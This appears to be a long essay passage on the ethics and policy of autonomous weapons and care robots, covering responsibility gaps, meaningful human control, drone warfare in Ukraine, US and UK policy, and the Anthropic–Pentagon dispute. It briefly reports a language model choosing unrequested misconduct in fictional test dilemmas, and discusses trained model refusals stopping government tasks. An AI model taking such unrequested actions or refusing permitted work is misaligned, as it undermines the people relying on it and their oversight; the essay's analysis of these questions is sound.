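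Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies this minimum of respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but are too young to be held responsible for them. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

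The argument depends on how independent the weapon is. In a later interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow compares a robot that merely reacts to its surroundings to a landmine, for which the people who designed or laid it are responsible. He thinks this holds however sophisticated the robot's computer is, as long as it lacks consciousness and volition. He thought no military robot of the time was anywhere near independent enough for his argument to apply. The landmine comparison fits less well for a robot run by a language model, which may choose a kind of misconduct that nobody asked for, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in some of Anthropic's fictional dilemmas.

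### Tolerable risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the example of child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. They hold that Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group in central Africa, is clearly responsible for killings by its child soldiers, along with the other adults who armed and led them. They argue that it is negligent to give someone a dangerous task they are not competent to do, even if they are nearly competent.

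This closes the gap when the people who deployed the robot should have known it was not good enough. It does not help the daughter, because the care home had good evidence that its robot was better than the nurses. For such cases, Simpson and Müller propose a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system morally has to be. If a bridge fails to carry its stated load, the engineer or the inspector is to blame. A driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge limited to five tons is to blame for the result. But if the bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

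In the same way, a robot could kill a civilian even if the regulator, the engineers and the commander had all done what they should. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would then be to blame. They focus instead on whether it was fair to expose the civilian to the risk. They illustrate fairness with a population of 20 million, in which everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
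|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but is unfair, because it benefits everyone else by making a million people five times as likely to die. Policy G is acceptable because everyone becomes safer, although some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G by taking one side's soldiers out of danger and making the other side's civilians safer. They require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

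This is a good answer to Sparrow if the weapons make each civilian safer, but an average can hide a case like F. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 20 of the 10,000 civilians in a district, and robots only 10. If 8 of those 10 are among the 500 farmers whose tools look like rifles to a sensor, a farmer's risk rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 60. A care home should also check whether its robot is more dangerous for some residents, such as those whose speech it understands poorly.

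The comparison also has to include how often an army attacks. Sparrow worries that governments will go to war more readily if they can send robots. Weapons that halved civilian deaths per attack would still kill more civilians overall if the army attacked three times as often.

### What a commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have enough of it. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and would not occur if she did not give it. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region controls whether anyone there faces the risk of a bombing, but not whether the weapon bombs particular soldiers.

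Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies but is plainly responsible. People with good intentions can be responsible for a risk too. If a mountain rescue fails and a ranger dies, the commander who ordered it must explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if nobody can blame her for it.

This gives the daughter someone to question, since the manager who withdrew human review can explain why she accepted the risk. The manager cannot explain why the robot failed that night, and Sparrow thinks relatives are owed the reasons for a death. But an artillery officer whose shell hits the wrong house cannot explain much more than the manager can, and Sparrow does not object to artillery on these grounds.

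The reply works less well when the commander did not know the risk. Himmelreich notes that responsibility traditionally requires knowledge as well as control. A manufacturer that concealed the robot's failures should answer for them. Sparrow's example of the aircraft is harder, because an officer can accept the risk of mistakes without accepting the risk of a deliberate massacre.

### Liability without fault

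A simpler solution is for whoever deploys a robot to accept liability for everything it does, whether or not they are at fault. With Arkin's responsibility advisor, operators accept responsibility before a mission by typing their names, but this gives them no more control over the robot. Sparrow expects armies to hold commanders strictly liable, and thinks they must if they use genuinely intelligent weapons at all, but he doubts that this is fair. When soldiers disobey, a commander who took all feasible steps to prevent it has a defence because responsibility passes to the soldiers, but it cannot pass to a robot.

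Strict liability is fairer when it leads to compensation than when it leads to prison. Simpson and Müller point out that a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. Similarly, a care home can insure itself against its robot's mistakes, and the premiums give it a reason to prevent them. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, so a law that punished officers who had neither would be unjust and hard to enforce. Compensation doesn't explain why someone died, so the home should have to investigate each death as well as pay for it.

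### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers object to a machine making the decision, even if a human answers for it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, and that even a weapon that always chose correctly would not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who obeys all the laws of war but joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. There seems to be something wrong with sending him, even though his conduct is correct. Unlike him, the weapon has no hatred, but it also lacks good motives.

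Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots also lack capacities people rely on for moral decisions, such as empathy. St Amant and colleagues imagine a man, John, who knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. We would worry about him even if he had always been a model citizen.

Much of this worry is about what such people will do next. The racist may stop obeying the law when he thinks nobody is watching, and John has no reason of his own to keep behaving well. Similar worries apply to robots, and they fit Anthropic's finding that training works better when it includes the reasons for good behaviour. But these are worries about reliability, which people can test.

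Suppose tests show that the racist soldier would wrongly kill fewer civilians than the decent soldier who could replace him. It would be hard to justify the extra deaths to the victims' families by pointing to the decent soldier's motives. Motives might still decide between two equally reliable candidates. They matter more in care work, where a nurse's concern is part of what she gives the patient.

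Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's. He thinks it is incoherent to treat the weapon as a genuine decision-maker that is not responsible for its decisions. In his view, the decisions belong to the people who built and deployed it, so we should examine their reasons. Townsend and colleagues took a similar view of their care robot in 2025. This view is convincing for explicit rules about refused medicines, but less so for a language model, whose makers may never have considered the case.

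### What victims are owed

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected to autonomous weapons on behalf of the people the weapons would kill. Asaro argued that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human has judged it justified, and that nobody may delegate this judgement to a machine. Heyns argued that a machine treats a person as a mere target, and that something neither moral nor mortal should not have the power of life and death over people.

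The usual reply is that the first duty to victims is to reduce wrongful deaths, and only then to have a human decide. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that refusing to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also leave a commander with "dirty hands", the guilt of someone who does wrong to prevent a greater evil. Filler insists that humans must bear this burden whichever way they decide. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also opposes a ban, but does not conclude that armies ought to use the weapons.

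Civilians who did not know which of them would be hit would probably prefer the weapon that wrongly killed fewer of them. An artilleryman does not consider each person under his shells either, so the dignity argument would also make much ordinary warfare wrong. The dignity argument is stronger when a weapon selects an individual, because a human might spare someone the rules allow him to kill. The civilians' preference also supports using the weapon only if there is evidence that it kills fewer of them. Filler's commander has to choose between a human process and an AI that may be more precise but is less proven, and very few weapons are used enough to prove a low error rate.

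### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a slogan in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change to match if these were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

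The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver who is unable to control the car is still responsible for a crash because he chose to drink beforehand.

Here is how the two conditions apply to a refused medicine.

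| Who or what decides | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The Andersons' robot, when the patient simply refuses | Met, because it reports sooner if the physician enters a more serious harm | Met if the physician understands how the robot uses the figures and accepts responsibility for them |
| The same robot, when the last dose made the patient sick | Not met, because her reason makes no difference | Met if someone knew of this limit and accepted responsibility for it |
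| A language model | Met only if its verdict follows the facts and not the wording | Doubtful if nobody at the home knows where the model fails |
| A nurse who approves everything | Not met, because her answer is always the same | Not met by her if she does not know the robot's weaknesses |

Ethical simulation helps a robot meet the tracking condition because it makes the robot's actions depend on how they would affect people. But the robot can track only the effects it represents, which for Winfield's consequence engine were falls and collisions.

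No program can meet the tracing condition by itself, and an organisation can fail it even if everyone in it knows something relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, which leaves a gap in responsibility. A care home could avoid this by naming one person to answer for the robot, showing her its known failures, and giving her the power to take it out of service.

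Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and a swindler who used Vanderelst and Winfield's deceptive robot would have the same control. The conditions also do not determine whose reasons a robot should track when, for example, a patient refuses a medicine and her reasons conflict with her physician's.

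### When "approve" is not control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. The action would not happen without her, but she would press the button whether or not the action was right.

Approval rates give a rough measure of this. The weaker supervisor in the earlier calculations approved 99% of the robot's right choices and 70% of its wrong ones, a difference of 29 percentage points. For a nurse who approves everything, the difference is zero. A robot that works without approval might call a nurse in 98% of the cases where people who know the facts think it should, and in 3% of the others, a difference of 95 points. If someone who understands this robot also answers for it, it is under more meaningful human control than one whose nurse approves everything.

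Designers can make the tracking condition easier to meet by simplifying the robot's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. War offers fewer opportunities to do this. Asaro wants a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, whereas the legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks proper planning before deployment can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but they doubt today's commanders could exercise it. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians might be present, whether the weapon could comply with the law there, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

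### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the wrong person may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One example is the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after a Patriot missile shot down the F/A-18.

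Philosophers have paid too little attention to how armies assign responsibility and to the incentives of their commanders, according to an article summarised by Adam Mickiewicz University. How responsibility is assigned also matters in a care home. If a nurse approves her fortieth request of the night and it turns out to be wrong, the log shows her name but probably not who decided that one nurse should handle 40 requests.

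The tracing condition offers her some protection. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, operators should check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. If the designers did not make it possible, or if managers left her no time to judge, they are responsible instead. An investigator could establish this only from records of her workload, her training and the information on her screen, so the home should keep these records.

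### Whether to build moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would avoid some of these problems by not building artificial moral agents (machines that do their own ethical reasoning). They find the usual arguments for such machines weak and want commercial development to stop until someone produces better arguments. They think a robot does not need ethical reasoning merely because it works in a hospital. Sparrow is equally sceptical and doubts that anyone can write an algorithm for judging whether a target is legitimate. He points out that even an enemy tank may stop being a legitimate target, for instance if it has just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren.

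Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They expect robots to need moral skills as they enter richer social settings. The case of the refused medicine supports their view, since a robot needs more than a concern for safety to know when to stop nagging. But a robot that passed every refusal to a nurse would not need ethics, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right wherever a nurse has time to handle the refusals.

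Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's alternative, restricting the robot's setting, is harder to apply to general-purpose robots. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good will have to make their own moral judgements. A household robot run by a language model can receive almost any instruction, including one to hurt somebody, so it has to be able to recognise and refuse such an instruction. Manufacturers can build in that ability without advertising the robot as moral or suggesting that the robot, rather than the manufacturer, will be responsible for the result.

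## Weapons that select and attack targets

Unlike a household robot, a weapon cannot refuse every order to hurt somebody, because hurting people is often its purpose. Its designers therefore have to decide whom it may attack and in what circumstances. The laws of war set the main requirements. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises them, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. Arkin developed his governor because he thinks robots could eventually meet these requirements better than soldiers do.

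### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin's best-known evidence about soldiers is a 2006 US Army mental health survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought all non-combatants should count as insurgents. About one in ten admitted to hitting a non-combatant or damaging property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

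These figures show that the human standard is far from perfect. But most of them measure attitudes, not unlawful killings, and Arkin had no equivalent figures for a robot to compare them with.

He instead gives six reasons in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. Future sensors may observe a battlefield better than people can, and a robot can combine information from many sources faster. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence might deter some.

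Several of these reasons don't support letting a robot fire by itself. A robot can report war crimes without being armed, and better sensors would also help a human decision-maker. Even the first reason, probably the strongest, also applies to remotely piloted drones, whose operators are out of danger too. Freedom from anger and scenario fulfilment is a better argument for autonomy, though machines have a problem similar to scenario fulfilment, since Patriot's criteria for enemy missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

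A robot does not need to protect itself, but this helps civilians only if the army programs it to hold fire in doubtful cases. An army may not want to do that with a one-way drone that has two minutes of battery left, because the drone will be lost whether or not it attacks.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has recently come to support Arkin's view. In 2014, a University of Birmingham commission he chaired doubted that autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. According to Mail.ru's *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс*, a Russian summary of an interview with The Guardian, Omand now believes that AI can give such weapons a "moral framework". The software would check the same things as a drone operator, such as whether the target is lawful and whether civilians would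 die. He still wants some form of human control over the weapons.

### Distinction, proportionality and surrender

How hard it is to tell fighters from civilians depends heavily on how many of each there are. Suppose a weapon's software recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters. The table compares two places with 1,000 people each.

| | Village | Front line |
|---|---|---|
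| Fighters | 20 | 980 |
| Civilians | 980 | 20 |
| Fighters the software labels as fighters | 19 | 931 |
| Civilians the software labels as fighters | About 20 | Fewer than 1 |
| Civilians as a share of everyone it labels as a fighter | About 51% | About 0.04% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, but in the village half of the people it would attack are civilians. A good record at the front would therefore prove very little about how the weapon would perform in the village. Soldiers' results would depend on location in the same way, so a fair test of Arkin's claim would compare robots with soldiers in the same village.

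Proportionality is even harder because the value of a target depends on the commander's plans. A bridge may be worth a great deal while enemy tanks are approaching it and almost nothing once they have crossed. Arkin's governor compares the expected harm with a grade of military necessity, which somebody has to keep up to date.

Surrender would remain a problem even with better cameras. Arkin's governor would hold fire and call friendly forces to take the prisoner. But suppose no friendly forces were near, and a one-way attack drone reliably spared anyone who raised both hands. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up their rifles once it had gone. The army that owned the drones would then be tempted to loosen the rule against attacking people with raised hands, and people who really were surrendering would die. A human operator can be tricked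 too, but can at least watch whether the person starts walking towards captivity.

### From missiles at sea to people in a town

These objections apply much more to some military tasks than to others. The table ranks six tasks by how much ethical judgement they need at the moment of attack, from least to most.

| Task | Example | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship | Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, and Aegis, which directs a warship's missiles | Whether the object is a missile or an aircraft |
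| Shooting down missiles over land | Patriot | The same, with many friendly aircraft about |
| Destroying radars | Harpy, an Israeli drone | Whether the radar is military and who is near it |
| Destroying tanks | The weapon with a profile for an armoured vehicle | Also whether the crew is surrendering |
| Attacking soldiers at the front | A drone that recognises people | Whether each person is a medic, wounded or surrendering |
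| Attacking fighters among civilians | The same drone over a town | All of this, and who is a fighter at all |

Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship suits a machine because a missile carries no people and leaves very little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so a supervisor who needs eight seconds to intervene would have two left. People can settle the ethical question in advance by deciding that the ship's gun may fire at anything that approaches fast enough on a certain course. Arkin notes that at least 30 countries had or were developing weapons that people supervise without directing each use of force.

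Even at sea, the ranking depends on what else is in the area. Aegis can engage targets much farther away than Phalanx can, so airliners may be within its range. The Vincennes carried Aegis, and its crew made the fatal mistake, which somewhat supports Arkin's position.

How much judgement an attack needs depends as much on the place as on the target. Destroying a tank in an empty desert needs less than destroying a radar on the roof of a block of flats. An ethical governor would have little to do in the first task and a great deal in the second, but there it would also depend on less reliable information.

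### What limits weapons in service

No weapon in service is publicly known to have an ethical governor. In 2017, Arkin described the field as very early basic research and thought its use in war was probably "a decade or two away". The closest military example in his survey is a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School that checks the plans of unmanned underwater vehicles before a mission and keeps the vehicles out of forbidden areas. Its researchers tested this on searches rather than attacks.

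Existing weapons rely on cruder limits, the most important of which is the type of target. Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks objects that emit radar signals, so it will not attack someone carrying a tool such as a rake. Limits on area keep a weapon away from places where civilians or their property might match its target profile. Weapons also need time limits because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. Even if an officer has checked that a valley is empty, a family driving at 60 kilometres an hour could arrive from 30 kilometres away within half an hour.

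Unlike a governor, these limits do not require the weapon to interpret the scene, and a commander can check them before launch. They are also crude. Restricting Harpy to radars, for example, does not protect a technician who is repairing one.

Policy can also limit a weapon's autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American company. They can find and track targets and coordinate attacks in a swarm, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A change in orders, and perhaps in software, can move a drone like this from "in the loop" to "on the loop" without visibly changing it.

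That makes it hard to establish what a weapon did. In 2021, a United Nations report described the use of Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

### Ukraine and the broken link

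Radio jamming in the war in Ukraine has given armies a strong practical reason to remove the operator. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio, and an enemy jammer can block these signals with noise. When the link fails, the drone can abandon the attack, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or look for a target by itself.

Abandoning the attack is the safest choice for civilians but wastes the drone. Continuing towards a target a human has chosen preserves most of the human judgement, at least for the last few seconds. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their course without a signal, choose among the targets and explode on impact. Everything nearby was on a military airfield,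 which limited the harm a drone could do by picking the wrong aircraft.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Ukraine's Saker Scout uses computer vision to recognise and attack preset classes of military target, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek article based on Financial Times reporting. The same article says that Russia's Lancet drones reportedly have advanced targeting abilities, but that it is unclear how far people take part in the final decision. Ukrainian intelligence describes another Russian drone, the V2U, as autonomous, and Just Security notes that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

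In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. This was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). One case does not show how often such drones hit the wrong people, and earlier cases may have gone unnoticed because investigators cannot easily tell whether a person chose the target. Piloted drones have also killed civilians in this war, so a useful comparison would be the number of wrongful deaths per attack for each kind of drone.

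Drones can sometimes work despite jamming without being autonomous. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps the operator in the loop.

### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without anyone approving the individual target. A 2018 official paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level differs between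 weapons and situations.

The directive is more specific about testing and approval. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only stop. Developers must repeat the tests whenever machine learning changes how the weapon operates, so a weapon that kept adjusting itself, like Matthias's lift, would need repeated testing. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must notify Congress.

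The directive has a separate category for weapons with the human out of the loop, but officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive human-out-of-the-loop weapon, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon.

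The boundary between the categories is unclear too. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones find and attack them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets. A time limit would help, because the operator's choice means less as time passes.

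In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that in current systems a human in the loop initiates actions, and it describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

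The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. A Pentagon official responded to the report, insisting that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine is partly about the future.

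Human approval did not prevent a mistaken American strike during the war in Iran that hit a girls' school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The target data was reportedly out of date. War on the Rocks reports that an AI algorithm had identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help in such cases, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Using a program as an extra check on human approval is easier to justify than using it as a replacement, because a false alarm would take an analyst only a few minutes to review.

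In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Democrats in Congress fear that the update will weaken safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version and later studied automation bias with Kahn, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the central role of human judgement into law. A Senate bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define this phrase, which comes from the directive.

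The Pentagon is building an organisation to field these weapons faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, which could leave operators less time for each attack.

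### British policy

Britain's stated policy is closer to requiring a human, but it is also flexible. The Ministry of Defence says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon and wants "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. In January 2026, the ministry chose 26 companies to develop software for Asgard, a programme for finding and striking targets faster and at longer range.

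In May 2026, armed forces minister Al Carns told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. He did not think this contradicted official policy. In November, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on plans for targeting that would be "autonomous by default, human by exception".

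How much human control that phrase allows depends on what counts as an exception. If the system must stop and ask a person whenever it is unsure or civilians may be present, this is a form of selective deferral, which misses errors the system makes with confidence. If "exception" means only that an officer may step in, the officer is merely on the loop.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the plans on behalf of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, partly because the ministry fails to record civilian harm. This is a problem even for supporters of the plans, because without a count of the civilians killed in human-approved strikes, the ministry could not show that an autonomous system kills fewer.

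On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that covers human oversight. The targeting plans are compatible with his call only if setting a weapon's limits in advance counts as control. His government is also investing heavily in military AI. In August, it agreed a partnership with Ukraine that lets Britain train its systems on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks.

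### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who sets the limits when a weapon uses a company's language model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract, and the military used Claude on classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

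In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refuses to let the company's models run fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepts that such weapons may one day be essential to national defence, but argues that today's leading models are not reliable enough to run them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. Amodei also argues that the weapons cannot match the judgement of professional troops without safeguards that do not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept.

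The Pentagon's argument is about another kind of dependability. An army needs to know that its equipment will work when a commander gives a lawful order. The D.C. Circuit's judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) recounts that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract prohibited using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Amodei had written that Anthropic never objected to particular operations, so the two sides seem to disagree about the facts as well.

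On 3 March 2026, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon then ordered the company's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the results differed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that a California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court found that enforcing contract terms in good faith does not qualify as either.

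On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motives. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

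The ruling settles, at least for now, whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, but not whether any language model is reliable enough to select targets. Excluding Claude does not make another company's model more accurate. Anthropic's warning about reliability is well founded, because models still judged physical risks poorly in the tests by Cui and colleagues, and proving a low error rate takes many trials.

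The Pentagon's concern about refusals is also reasonable. Holding fire is a safe default for a drone over a town, but if a missile defence system refuses to fire, a ship's crew may die. Officers can read the rules of Arkin's governor before a mission, whereas a trained model may refuse for reasons that neither they nor the company predicted. An army can plan for prohibitions in a contract more easily than for refusals trained into a model, so a supplier that wants limits should at least publish them and let the army test when the model refuses.

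Keeping a human in the loop would not remove all the concerns about language models in war. NOTUS reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If an officer spent 30 minutes checking each target, the checks would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 officers. An army can provide that many officers, especially if it prepares targets beforehand, but it could also promise human approval without providing enough of them.

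### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but it has no rules specifically for them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

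In September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement. This was real progress because the group includes countries that oppose a treaty. But the experts left the review conference to decide whether the agreement would be legally binding. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November.

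The conference postponed the question. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

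About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though Ukrainian forces use increasingly autonomous drones.

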